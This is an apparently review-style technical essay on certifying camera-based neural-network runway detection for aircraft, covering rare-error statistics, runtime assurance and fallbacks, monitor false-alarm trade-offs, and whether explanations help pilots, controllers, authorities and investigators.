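*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) applies the method to runway cameras. The consistency check of Valentin and colleagues detects faults but does not bound the error that remains when it finds none. A protection level provides this bound, and comparing it with an alert limit determines whether the crew can use the camera guidance or must rely on other instruments. This would define "sufficient confidence" in metres, provided the stated uncertainty is accurate for very rare errors as well as ordinary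 ones.

Tests of calibration say little about such rare errors. In photographs of people, Klushyn and colleagues found that large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose the error in a corner's position really follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance:

| | Normal distribution | Student-t, same variance |
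|---|---|---|
| Share of errors inside the region meant to hold 95% | 95% | 93.6% |
| Errors of more than five standard deviations | 1 in 268,000 | 1 in 266 |

An engineer testing the 95% region would see a difference of little more than one percentage point and might well accept the normal distribution, even though very large errors would be a thousand times more common than it predicts. The normal distribution fitted runway corners much better than joints, but the researchers' calibration curves run only from 1% to 99%. For an approach like LPV-200, the errors that matter are tens of thousands of times rarer than those at the end of that range.

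### From a threshold to a safety target

Deciding how much confidence is sufficient requires a limit on how often a wrong answer may reach the pilot or autopilot. Schweighofer and colleagues require minimum performance figures based on risk, followed by a statistical test on independent samples from the intended domain. The limit on wrong answers should come from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. European guidance for large aeroplanes allows a failure with major consequences at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one at most once in 10 million.

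Suppose the assessment allows dangerously wrong guidance on 1 approach in 10 million, and a comparison with satellite navigation catches 99 of every 100 wrong answers from the camera-based runway finder. The runway finder can then be wrong on 1 approach in 100,000 and still meet that limit. This calculation assumes that the comparison works equally well in conditions where the runway finder is more likely to be wrong. If the pilot were the check instead, fog could cause both to fail at once, and the runway finder would need to be wrong much less often.

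Even an error rate of 1 in 100,000 is hard to demonstrate. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Establishing a bound of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without an error. A single error raises the number to about 474,000.

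By this standard, the hypothetical test of 10,000 frames proves little. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the system answered 8,000 frames and got 8 wrong, an error rate of 0.10%. The 95% upper bound is 0.18%, and that bound assumes the frames were independent and the engineer chose the threshold before seeing the results. An engineer who tries many thresholds and reports the best one will understate the error rate.

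Video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames a second, a two-minute approach produces 3,600 frames, so 300,000 frames cover only about 83 approaches. If the frames from an approach tend to be all correct or all wrong, the engineer has in effect run 83 trials, and the upper bound is 3/83, or 3.6%. Even a milder correlation of 0.1 between any two frames from the same approach reduces the 300,000 frames to the equivalent of about 830 independent ones.

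The danger of errors also depends on how they are grouped. A frame error rate of 0.10% could mean three or four scattered bad frames on every approach, which other software can smooth out, or one approach in 1,000 that is wrong from beginning to end. An applicant should therefore state the target per approach and count each approach as one trial.

Synthetic images are cheaper than real ones, but even if all of the roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 were independent and a detector made no errors on them, they would support an upper bound on its error rate of only about 1 in 37,000. That bound would not apply to images from sources outside the collection.

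A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making four landings a day, would complete 300,000 real approaches in about two years. The runway finder could run on all of them without showing its output to the crew, while the manufacturer compared its answers with the aircraft's recorded position. Many of those approaches would use the same airports in similar weather, so the full set would count as fewer than 300,000 independent trials.

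## What must happen when a system refuses to answer?

If the runway finder gives no answer during an approach, the airliner keeps descending at about 12 feet a second, so another instrument, the pilot or an automatic manoeuvre has to take over. A knowledge limit therefore protects the aircraft only if the fallback works in the conditions that caused the refusal and there is still time to use it.

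### A trusted function behind the complex one

Engineers call the usual arrangement runtime assurance. They pair a complex function that they cannot fully verify before flight with a simpler one that they can, and a monitor helps determine which one controls the aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers this as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show in advance that each component is safe enough given the risks of its failure. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft.

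The Simplex architecture is a common design of this kind. For a runway finder that steers the autopilot, it might look like this:

| Part | In the runway finder | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The camera and neural network | Nothing, since the design assumes it can fail |
| Trusted function | Conventional software that flies a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the approach and climbs away | Safety from every position in which it may have to take over |
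| Monitor | Checks on the picture, the confidence score and the aircraft's position | A warning while the trusted function can still recover |
| Switch | Logic that selects which commands reach the autopilot | The right selection every time |

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the subject, explains that the design is attractive for certification because the heavy burden of proof moves from the complex function to the other three parts, which engineers can build from conventional software. But according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the trusted function and the switching logic run correctly, and the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex function. It would not protect against a computer failure that stopped all four parts at once.

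Airliners already use a version of this idea. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller is highly optimised. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The runway finder is a harder case because Simplex depends on the monitor having the aircraft's correct position, and here the untrusted network supplies that position. If the network places the runway 40 metres too far left and the monitor relies on the same estimate, the aircraft will seem to be on course. The monitor must either use an independent source, such as satellite navigation, or assess from the images whether the network is reliable, which the monitors described earlier did poorly.

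### How early the switch must act

Control must pass to the trusted function while that function can still keep the aircraft safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the positions and speeds where this is possible recoverable states. Designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the aircraft could move between two checks, and switch as soon as the aircraft leaves the smaller set.

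For example, suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second along a runway whose edge is 10 metres from the centreline, and its nose points 10 degrees towards the edge. The trusted function brakes at 1 metre per second squared without changing the heading. The aircraft needs 12.5 metres to stop and moves 2.2 metres sideways while it does, so it can recover if it is no more than 7.8 metres from the centreline when braking starts. If the monitor checks once a second, the aircraft can drift another 0.9 metres between checks, so the switch has to act at about 7 metres from the centreline. With the nose pointing 30 degrees towards the edge, the same calculation gives 1.25 metres, so the system would have to brake almost as soon as the aircraft left the centreline.

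The more capable the trusted function is, the later the system can switch to it. If the function could both steer and brake, the aircraft could safely go closer to the edge before the switch, but engineers would have more to verify.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the controllers' commands during operation instead of requiring advance proof that the backup is safe. Even the backup can therefore be a neural network. In simulations with groups of F-16 aircraft, the design prevented collisions although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks still depend on accurate aircraft positions, which a runway finder may get wrong in fog.

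### Collision avoidance with the old tables in reserve

A fallback that gives the right answer is better than one that only stops the aircraft. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, allows such a fallback because its correct answers are already stored in tables. Once a second, it looks up the encounter and selects one of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

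The tables need up to 4 GB of memory, while recent flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB. Researchers had replaced the tables with 45 small neural networks that need about 3 MB, but *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that nobody had proved these networks would prevent every collision.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined the two:

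1. They trained networks to reproduce the tables as exactly as possible.
2. They divided the possible encounters into boxes, using the values in the tables as boundaries.
3. For each box, verification software tried to prove that the network could give only instructions that the tables also give there.
4. Where the proof failed, they kept the table entries.

In flight, a check module finds the box for the current encounter. The system uses the tables if the proof failed for that box and the network otherwise.

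*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) later reported the results. The smaller version needed about 122 MB for the networks and 162 kB for the retained table entries, and the networks agreed with the tables in 95.4% of cases. The larger version needed 218 MB and 39 kB, with 95.8% agreement. Compared with 4 GB, the smaller version saves about 97% of the memory and the larger about 95%.

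The reported sizes are hard to reconcile with the design. One of the smaller networks has about 13,300 weights, so 45 of them, at four bytes per weight, should need only about 2.4 MB. The real saving may therefore be larger than reported. But the proofs covered only one speed for each aircraft, which Damour and colleagues believe is usually the worst case. That left 304,000 boxes to check, compared with about 36.8 million for all the speeds in the tables.

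Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center applied the method to two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal manoeuvres and one for vertical. They ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Retained table entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
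| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Share of points the networks answer correctly | 99.65% | 97.77% |

The combined system gives the correct instruction at every point by construction. A worse network only makes the retained table larger. The system answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation.

The claimed saving is less convincing because Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that the full system needs, although their tables cover a much smaller problem. The horizontal system has about 2.2 million points and the vertical one about 36.5 million. A plain list with one byte per point would store the same instructions in about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than either combined system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. They also warn that their sizes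 are a poor guide to those of a production system, where compression matters more.

The guarantee is also limited to the points in the tables, and the system treats every real encounter as the nearest point. The tables contain 41 values for the other aircraft's relative heading, or about one every nine degrees, so the answer for a heading between two values depends on rounding. The boxes that Damour and colleagues used avoid this problem because each proof covers a whole box.

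Neither method would work for the runway finder, because both need a reference that gives the right answer for every input, and no such reference exists for pictures of runways. The runway finder's monitor therefore has to estimate whether the network is wrong, and it has no stored answer to use when it abstains.

### Stopping a taxiing aircraft in time

On the ground, the aircraft can usually just stop. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied this with TaxiNet, the camera-based taxiing system, in a simulated Cessna 208B moving at 5 metres per second. They looked for the positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds if the network kept steering. Simulating a million runs would have taken an estimated 70 days. Instead, they recorded the network's steering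 at about a million sampled positions and trained a second network on these records to predict the outcome, which took about 15 hours in all.

Some of the failures were unexpected. From one starting position in the morning, the network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. At night the strip was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied normally from the same position. From another position, the aircraft left the runway at night because darkness hid the real centreline. Restricting the system to daylight would have prevented the second failure but not the first. In all conditions, an aircraft that started too close to the edge could not turn back in time.

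Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a failure detector on pictures labelled by whether the aircraft would leave the runway. Most monitors instead detect errors in the network's position estimate, but an error of two metres may be harmless near the centreline and serious near the edge. The team set the alarm threshold using a form of conformal prediction that considers only pictures from failing runs. This guarantees that the detector catches a chosen share of such pictures if new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, but it does not limit the number of false alarms.

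After an alarm, the aircraft slowed down or stopped, or satellite navigation took over the steering. This reduced the number of starting positions from which the aircraft left the runway. The detector also did better than detectors based on prediction error or uncertainty. The tests were simulations on five runways, with three times of day and two kinds of cloud, so they do not show how the detector would handle snow or a dirty lens.

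### Why most alarms may be false

A monitor can be right most of the time and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose conditions are outside the runway finder's domain on 1% of approaches. The monitor misses 5% of these, and 20% of the missed ones lead to a hazardous output. The overall rate is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0001, or 1 approach in 10,000. Without the monitor it would be 1 in 500. Suppose also that the monitor raises a false alarm on 3% of approaches in normal conditions. In 100,000 approaches, this gives:

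| Conditions | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 950 | 50, of which 10 hazardous | 1,000 |
| Normal | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| All | 3,920 | 96,080 | 100,000 |

The monitor raises false alarms on about 3% of all approaches. About three in four of its alarms are false because normal approaches are 99 times as common as abnormal ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, only about 3% of its alarms would be false.

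These invented rates are generous to the monitor, since the ones that Dario and colleagues tested on single runway pictures did far worse.

Changing the alarm threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. To see how steep the trade can be, suppose the monitor gives each approach a score, and that scores in normal and abnormal conditions follow two normal distributions of equal width. If they are far enough apart to produce the rates above, other thresholds would give these results per 100,000 approaches:

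| Abnormal approaches missed | Hazardous outputs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 360 | 31% |
| 5% | 10 | 2,970 | 76% |
| 1% | 2 | 11,400 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 16,900 | 94% |

Reducing the misses from 20% to 5% adds about 87 false alarms for each hazardous output it prevents. Reducing them from 5% to 0.5% adds about 1,550. Only the last row meets the earlier example's safety target of at most 1 wrong approach in 100,000, and the system would then withhold its guidance on almost 18% of approaches.

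A better monitor would separate the two distributions further and reduce both kinds of mistake. A second, independent source of position data might improve safety more than any change to the threshold.

### Handing over to a pilot

The consequences of an alarm depend on what the pilot has to do next. If the crew is already monitoring another working landing aid, they can continue with it. If the camera was the only guidance, they have to go around, which uses fuel, adds work for the crew and air traffic control, and carries some risk.

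Pilots have little time to respond to an alarm near the ground. At 140 knots on a three-degree glide path, an aircraft 200 feet above the runway is about 16 seconds from touchdown. If the pilot takes five seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act, the aircraft is down to about 140 feet when the go-around begins. If the alarm comes at 100 feet, the same delay leaves the aircraft below 40 feet, and it will sink further before it starts to climb.

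The pilot has no time to diagnose the cause at this height, so the crew needs to know before the approach how to respond to an alarm. Designers can also set a height below which the approach may continue only if the system is working normally, so that most refusals come early enough for the crew to act.

A pilot who has seen many false alarms may stop responding to them. This is already a concern with TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that airliners use now. Christensen and colleagues say it often raises false alerts and adds needlessly to pilots' workload. If crews in the example above came to ignore one in ten genuine alarms, they would continue on 95 approaches outside the domain. If the 20% rate applied to these approaches too, 19 would lead to a hazardous output, raising the total from 10 to 29 per 100,000.

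Lowering the threshold is therefore risky. A more sensitive monitor catches more problems in theory, but it also gives crews more reason to doubt its alarms. If crews go around in response to fewer genuine alarms, risk may increase. Automatic go-arounds would not depend on crews believing the alarm, but aircraft would abandon thousands of normal approaches.

### Refusals in bad weather

According to *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available, and unnecessary interventions reduce availability. In aviation, necessary interventions also reduce availability, and they tend to occur close together, so the average rate of refusals can hide how inconvenient they are.

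If alarms were spread evenly at 3.9% of approaches, an airport with 30 arrivals an hour would have about one alarm an hour. But fog affects every aircraft at once, so all 30 could lose their camera guidance in the same hour. A system that is available for 96% of approaches may therefore be unavailable throughout the few hours when crews most want it. Air traffic control would then have to deal with a queue of aircraft that need another approach or another airport.

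A pilot who loses camera guidance on a clear day can look out of the window, but fog hides the runway from the pilot as well as the camera. An instrument landing system, which guides aircraft with radio beams, still works in fog, but an airport that has one gains less from a camera. The camera is most valuable at a small airfield without an instrument landing system, where the crew also has the fewest options if the camera system refuses to answer. The operator would have to load enough fuel before departure to reach an airport with better weather or equipment.

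The share of false alarms also changes with the weather. Suppose that on winter mornings at one airport, 10% of approaches are outside the domain instead of 1%. With the same monitor, only 22% of alarms would be false, but the rate of hazardous outputs would be ten times as high, at 1 in 1,000. A crew that learned to distrust alarms at sunny airports would be wrong to ignore them at this one. A safety case based on the average would also understate the risk for an airline that flies there every day.

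### When nobody can take over

An aircraft without a pilot has to respond on its own when one of its systems refuses to answer. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA presentation by Brat, divides safety functions into four levels of maturity. At the lowest level, the system only alerts a person. The second level relies on a human fallback, and at the third a human only oversees the system. At the highest level, the system has to detect the problem, assess it and respond alone. Brat lists a planned demonstration of medical deliveries at that level.

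An aircraft on a taxiway can safely stop, but one in the air has to keep flying until it can land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes a planner that chooses only actions that keep a fallback possible, even while the camera is working normally. The planner allows for errors in the aircraft's estimated position. Engineers set how large a position error they will accept before they consider the camera system faulty. A smaller limit makes the system switch to the fallback more readily.

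Suppose a delivery drone has 20 minutes of battery left and the nearest safe landing site is 12 minutes behind it. Each minute it flies onward uses a minute of battery and adds a minute to the return, so after four minutes it can no longer get back. The planner has to turn the drone back by then unless another site has come within reach, even if every monitor reports no problem.

The fallback must also work without whatever has failed. If the drone's camera stops working in fog and the emergency landing needs the same camera to find clear ground, the drone has no usable fallback. It could use satellite navigation to reach a site that the operator has surveyed and keeps clear of people, but jamming could disable satellite navigation too. The designers would then need another way to end the flight safely, and would need to show that fog and jamming occur together rarely enough for the remaining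 risk to be acceptable.

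## Does aviation need accurate explanations, or is tested performance enough?

A manufacturer could ask an authority to approve the runway finder based on its test results, monitors and fallback, without explaining any of its outputs. Researchers disagree about whether the authority should accept this. They dispute what explanations add to tests and how pilots and controllers use explanations.

### The case for explanations

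Explanations could make up for some of the traceability that machine learning removes, and they can reveal faults that tests miss. Suppose the runway finder relies on a road beside the runway, and 98% of airports have such a road. If the manufacturer tested at 20 randomly chosen airports, there would be a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that all of them had a road, in which case the runway finder would pass. The manufacturer would have to test at about 150 airports to have a 95% chance of including one without a road. An accurate overlay would reveal the fault in the first picture by highlighting the road.

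Vinuesa and colleagues compare this use of explanations to structural inspection, which shows why a structure holds up, not only how well it has performed so far. They want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". In their view, a model that relies on physically meaningful features is more likely to work in new conditions, and its explanations give auditors a record to examine if it fails. They concede that a perfect model would not need such explanations, but call the idea of a perfect model utopian.

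One proposal is to check explanations against known physics, such as conservation laws. This suits a model of airflow better than a network that finds runways in images, because no physical law determines which parts of an image the network should use. An explanation can also agree with physics and still misdescribe how the model works.

In the cockpit, an explanation can help the crew judge an output. A pilot who sees the overlay on a taxiway's edge lines has a reason to reject the network's marks. After an accident, investigators can see from the recorded output that the network marked the wrong strip of ground, but they also need to know why, and whether other aircraft with the same network would make the same mistake.

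### The case for tested performance

Aviation rules require equipment to perform its intended function safely, but not to give reasons for its outputs. Vidot and colleagues expect these rules to stay the same for models that stop learning before installation, although the standards for showing compliance would have to change. Authorities also license pilots based on exams and flight checks, without knowing how the pilots' brains reach decisions. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own decisions.

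Tests also measure how often the system makes errors, which is what passengers care about. If the runway finder completes 300,000 independent approaches without an error, its error rate is very probably below 1 in 100,000. Overlays can't support such an estimate, however many are examined.

Crews have little time to read explanations during an approach. A false explanation can be worse than none because it can lead a pilot to accept a wrong output or a designer to stop looking for a fault. Delseny and colleagues note that if researchers could derive a sufficiently complete causal model from a neural network, the model could replace the network.

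The comparison with conventional avionics is only partly right, however. Authorities approve conventional software based on tests and a record that links every line of code to a requirement, so an applicant who offers only tests of a neural network provides less evidence than aviation normally expects. The comparison with pilots is also limited, because examiners know from long experience how people fail, whereas a network may fail on an image that no pilot would find difficult.

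Tests of a neural network therefore need support from other evidence. Explanations could provide some of it, but so could formal proofs, runtime monitors and independent sensors.

### What certification experts think

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024. They recruited the experts through their own networks. All the experts came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there permanently, and all had some experience with both certification and explanation methods. The researchers withheld further details of the experts' backgrounds to protect their identities, so it is unclear whether any worked in aviation.

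The experts fell into two main groups. One expected explanation methods to have little influence on certification. Some in this group thought that other measures, such as minimum performance figures, would suffice, while others doubted that explanations could ever be robust or complete enough for complex systems. The second group wanted explanations to be part of certification, often because they had used them to find errors during development. But even they tended to see explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, and to consider human inspectors still essential.

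The experts' individual answers differ less than this division suggests. Three experts expected a low impact on certification, three low to medium, eight medium and one medium to high. Thirteen of the 15 said that explanation methods were not yet as good as they should be. The most optimistic expert pointed to the theoretical guarantees of methods such as Integrated Gradients, but those guarantees do not remove the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for such methods.

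Almost all the experts thought that nobody can truly measure explainability, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. A user study can show whether pilots understand an overlay, but not whether the overlay is accurate. One expert with a background in neuroscience argued that the only true explanation is the complete calculation from input to output, and that anything shorter is a justification after the fact. This goes too far, because some short explanations can be tested. An engineer can check the claim "The system would have rejected this runway without the threshold markings" by removing the markings from the input and running the system once.

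Another expert argued that two assumptions engineers usually make when testing software are unsafe for neural networks. The first is that one test represents a whole class of similar inputs. If conventional software sounds an alarm above 120 degrees, a test at 130 is good evidence of what happens at 131, because the same code runs. The second is that a competent programmer does not produce completely unpredictable errors. With a neural network, two pictures that look alike to a person can produce different outputs, and nobody wrote the rules that separate them. This weakens the case for relying on tests alone, but it does not make the available explanations more accurate.

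Fresz and colleagues do not expect more interviews to change their findings, because the interviewees' opinions converged. That is a strong claim to base on a small sample drawn from three neighbouring countries and the researchers' own networks. The interviews are better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what certifiers in general think.

### Five open questions from 2021

Delseny and colleagues ended their chapter on explainability with five open questions. At the time, they said, engineers still lacked concrete ways to show that an explanation of a machine-learning model was correct. EASA's guidance and later research answer some of the questions in part:

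| Question in 2021 | Answers since |
|---|---|
| How can the operator relate the information to what they already know? | EASA asks for clear and unambiguous explanations (EXP-11). Researchers have tried different displays on air traffic controllers. |
| How much information does the operator need for the action and the time available? | EASA asks applicants to define the detail and timing (EXP-13, EXP-15) and does not require real-time explanations in time-critical situations. |
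| To what extent does certification need explanations? | EASA links the end user's explanation to the system's level of authority. It expects explanations for developers and investigators at every level. |
| When is an explanation acceptable, and how can confidence in it be measured? | Researchers have deletion tests, the infidelity measure and proofs for small networks. EASA's Issue 02 asks for validity (EXP-17) but sets no measure or pass mark. |
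| How can investigators explain an accident? | EASA asks for recorded data (EXP-08, EXP-09) but does not prescribe a method for analysing the network. |

The fourth question matters most for explanation accuracy and remains largely open. Without an agreed measure, an authority cannot say how much weight to give an explanation in a certification file.

Delseny and colleagues partly answered the second question themselves. A person who takes over control from a system needs to know the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the system could not solve and the available actions. They do not need to understand the model's internal logic, and trying to do so could be counterproductive when they have to react fast. A person who supervises a working system and may override it instead needs to see at once which part of the surroundings led to the decision.

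For the runway finder, this suggests showing an overlay only while the system is working, and a message such as "visibility too low, use another landing aid" when it stops. The message states a knowledge limit, and explanation accuracy is a question only for the overlay.

### How air traffic controllers responded

Two European research projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, tested explanations on air traffic controllers. In both, a computer recommended how to keep aircraft apart.

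Westin, Borst and colleagues describe MAHALO's main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. It took place in Italy and Sweden with 34 controllers, 32 of whom provided usable data. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent and responded to its recommendations in 18 short simulations.

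The researchers varied the source of the recommendation, which matched the controller's own habits, the group's habits or neither. They also varied the amount of explanation:

- a line showing the recommended heading;
- the line and a diagram of which headings would lead to a conflict;
- the line, the diagram and a sentence explaining the solution, including how far apart it aimed to keep the aircraft.

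More explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded, and the trend was slightly negative. In one Italian scenario, more explanation raised agreement when the recommendation followed the group's habits, but lowered it when the recommendation came from either of the other two sources. Workload ratings differed significantly only in that scenario, and only by the source of the recommendation.

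Westin and colleagues think the extra information helped controllers see that the recommended distance differed from the one they preferred. They rightly conclude that an explanation should help people decide whether a recommendation suits the situation. Sometimes that means rejecting it, so lower acceptance is not necessarily a failure.

The experiment varied how much explanation controllers saw, but not how accurate it was. The explanations may not have described how the models produced their recommendations. The group's recommendations came from a network that processed a picture of the conflict and chose from 16 ranges of heading change. The distance between the aircraft follows from the new heading, so it may have been a result of the network's choice rather than the reason for it. There was too little data to train networks for the personal recommendations, so the researchers derived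 them from patterns in each controller's earlier solutions.

ARTIMATION gave controllers fuller explanations. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested 21 people, about half of them experts and half students near the end of their training. The recommendations came from a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and combines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the better ones. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the recommendation for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would use. They saw three displays:

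- the "black box", which showed only the solution and the instructions for carrying it out;
- a heat map of the safe and conflicting routes that the algorithm had explored;
- a storyboard with the solution in steps, possible alternatives and the last moment to act.

Participants understood the plain display better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either of the other displays. In interviews afterwards, all 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred it. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Some controllers said that the fuller explanations would take more time to analyse and could add to their workload, and that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen.

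A brain-activity measure of acceptance gave the opposite result. Students scored highest with the heat map and experts with the storyboard, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hurter and colleagues suggest that experts may have preferred the plain display partly because it resembled the tools they already use.

Inaccuracy probably does not explain the heat map's poor reception. The map was a smoothed record of routes the algorithm had tried, so it was close to the process that produced the recommendation. An explanation can be fairly accurate and still be unwelcome to someone who has to act quickly. Participants saw more use for the detailed displays in training, and the debriefings suggested that the displays might also suit planning, where people have more time. ARTIMATION built a tool for predicting delays, but its evaluation was offline and had nine participants,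 according to the EU's research database, CORDIS.

### Detecting wrong advice

Neither experiment measured whether explanations helped controllers detect wrong advice. Acceptance is a poor substitute for that measure because people also reject good advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, followed up an earlier project in which controllers sometimes rejected their own previous solutions when they mistakenly believed that a computer had produced them.

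Higher acceptance can hide an increase in risk. Suppose the runway finder produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Without an explanation, pilots accept 80% of the right outputs (760) and 40% of the wrong ones (20). With an explanation, they accept 90% of the right outputs (855) and 60% of the wrong ones (30). Total acceptance rises from 780 to 885, but pilots also accept 50% more wrong outputs.

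Experiments outside aviation suggest that explanations can lead people to rely too much on AI. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that when people judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with AI help, explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze puzzles when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. None of these tasks resembles flying an approach, but the maze result suggests that explanations on a cockpit display should point the pilot to something they can quickly verify.

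Pilots also over-rely on automation that gives no explanation. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots received a false engine-fire message that their other instruments did not support. Most shut down the engine anyway, and some later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

To test whether the accuracy of explanations affects pilots' decisions, researchers would have to vary whether the explanation is true as well as whether pilots see one. For the runway finder, one group of pilots could see an overlay of what the network actually used, another a convincing but false overlay, and a third no overlay. Each group would get both correct and incorrect outputs. The researchers would then count how often pilots followed incorrect outputs and rejected correct ones.

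Researchers cannot tell whether a system's explanations are accurate just by asking people whether they understand the system. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, which presents MAHALO's first results, describes the ideal system as "It's doing the right thing, and I understand why", but a controller who believed a false explanation could say the same.

### What the designer needs

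A designer can work with imperfect explanations because there is time to test them. If an overlay suggests that the network relies on the road, the designer can paint over the road in a hundred pictures and see whether the overlay's marks move. A false lead wastes some time, but a missed fault is more serious because the designer may conclude that the network is sound. It therefore makes sense to try several methods that fail in different ways.

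The experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed reported the most success with this kind of use, including finding errors in an image application and bias in a text application. They also reported failures. One expert found that the methods they tested could not detect frequency-based features in data recorded over time. For an engine monitor that relies on vibration, the explanation could therefore leave out the signal that determined the output.

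A statement of limits cannot replace explanations here. The designer can learn from it that the runway finder fails on grass strips, but not what the network uses instead of pavement to find runways.

### What the authority needs

Reliable limits are often more useful to an authority than explanations. The authority can write "daylight approaches to paved runways only" into an approval, require a monitor, and check whether the system stops outside those conditions. It needs accurate explanations mainly when an applicant offers them in place of other evidence, for example to show that the network does not rely on roads.

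Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers normally check whether evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. But a manufacturer can unknowingly submit a false overlay. Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Either the manufacturer guarantees that the explanation is correct, which they consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier examines how the manufacturer produced it, which requires expertise in explanation methods.

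As a practical compromise, the manufacturer could plant faults by training copies of the network to rely on known wrong cues, such as a road or a coloured patch, and then check whether the overlay reveals them. If the overlay revealed all of 60 independent, representative faults, the authority could say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 5% of faults of that kind. The result would not cover other kinds of fault, but it would add a number to the certification file, and EASA's guidance does not provide one.

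### What the pilot needs

On final approach, a reliable statement of the system's limits helps a pilot more than an explanation does. If the runway finder removes its marks when it should and gives a short reason, the pilot can act without working out what the network did. The reason still has to be true. If the camera lens were dirty, the message "Visibility too low" would mislead the crew, who might expect the system to recover when they left the fog.

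Explanations are more useful when the crew has time to check them. Forty minutes before landing, a cockpit assistant might recommend diverting because of fuel and weather. The crew can check both reasons against their own instruments and reports and catch factual errors. But they cannot detect reasons that the assistant left out, so its designers have to test for omissions before it enters service.

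### What the investigator needs

Investigators need the most accurate explanations because their findings can change or ground a whole fleet. They also have time to rerun the network on the recorded pictures with, for example, a shadow or a painted line removed, and see whether the output changes.

Delseny and colleagues stress that explanations must establish both the cause of a failure and its scope, which is harder to see in a learned model than in conventional code. If the runway finder marked a taxiway as a runway because its wet edge lines reflected the sun, investigators would need to know whether this could happen at other airports, in other seasons or only at that sun angle. They would have to test many altered images, and an overlay of the accident frame could only suggest where to begin.

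The aircraft also has to record what the crew saw. After the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, French investigators had to reconstruct the movements of the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilots' displays, because the flight recorder did not store their position, and they recommended recording it in future. The aircraft would also need to record the runway finder's overlay, since surviving pilots may misremember what it showed.

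A record of the monitors' results would show whether the system detected that it had reached a limit and whether the crew received a warning. If all the monitors reported normal conditions and the runway finder still marked the taxiway, the record would rule out a missed warning but would not explain why the finder made the error.
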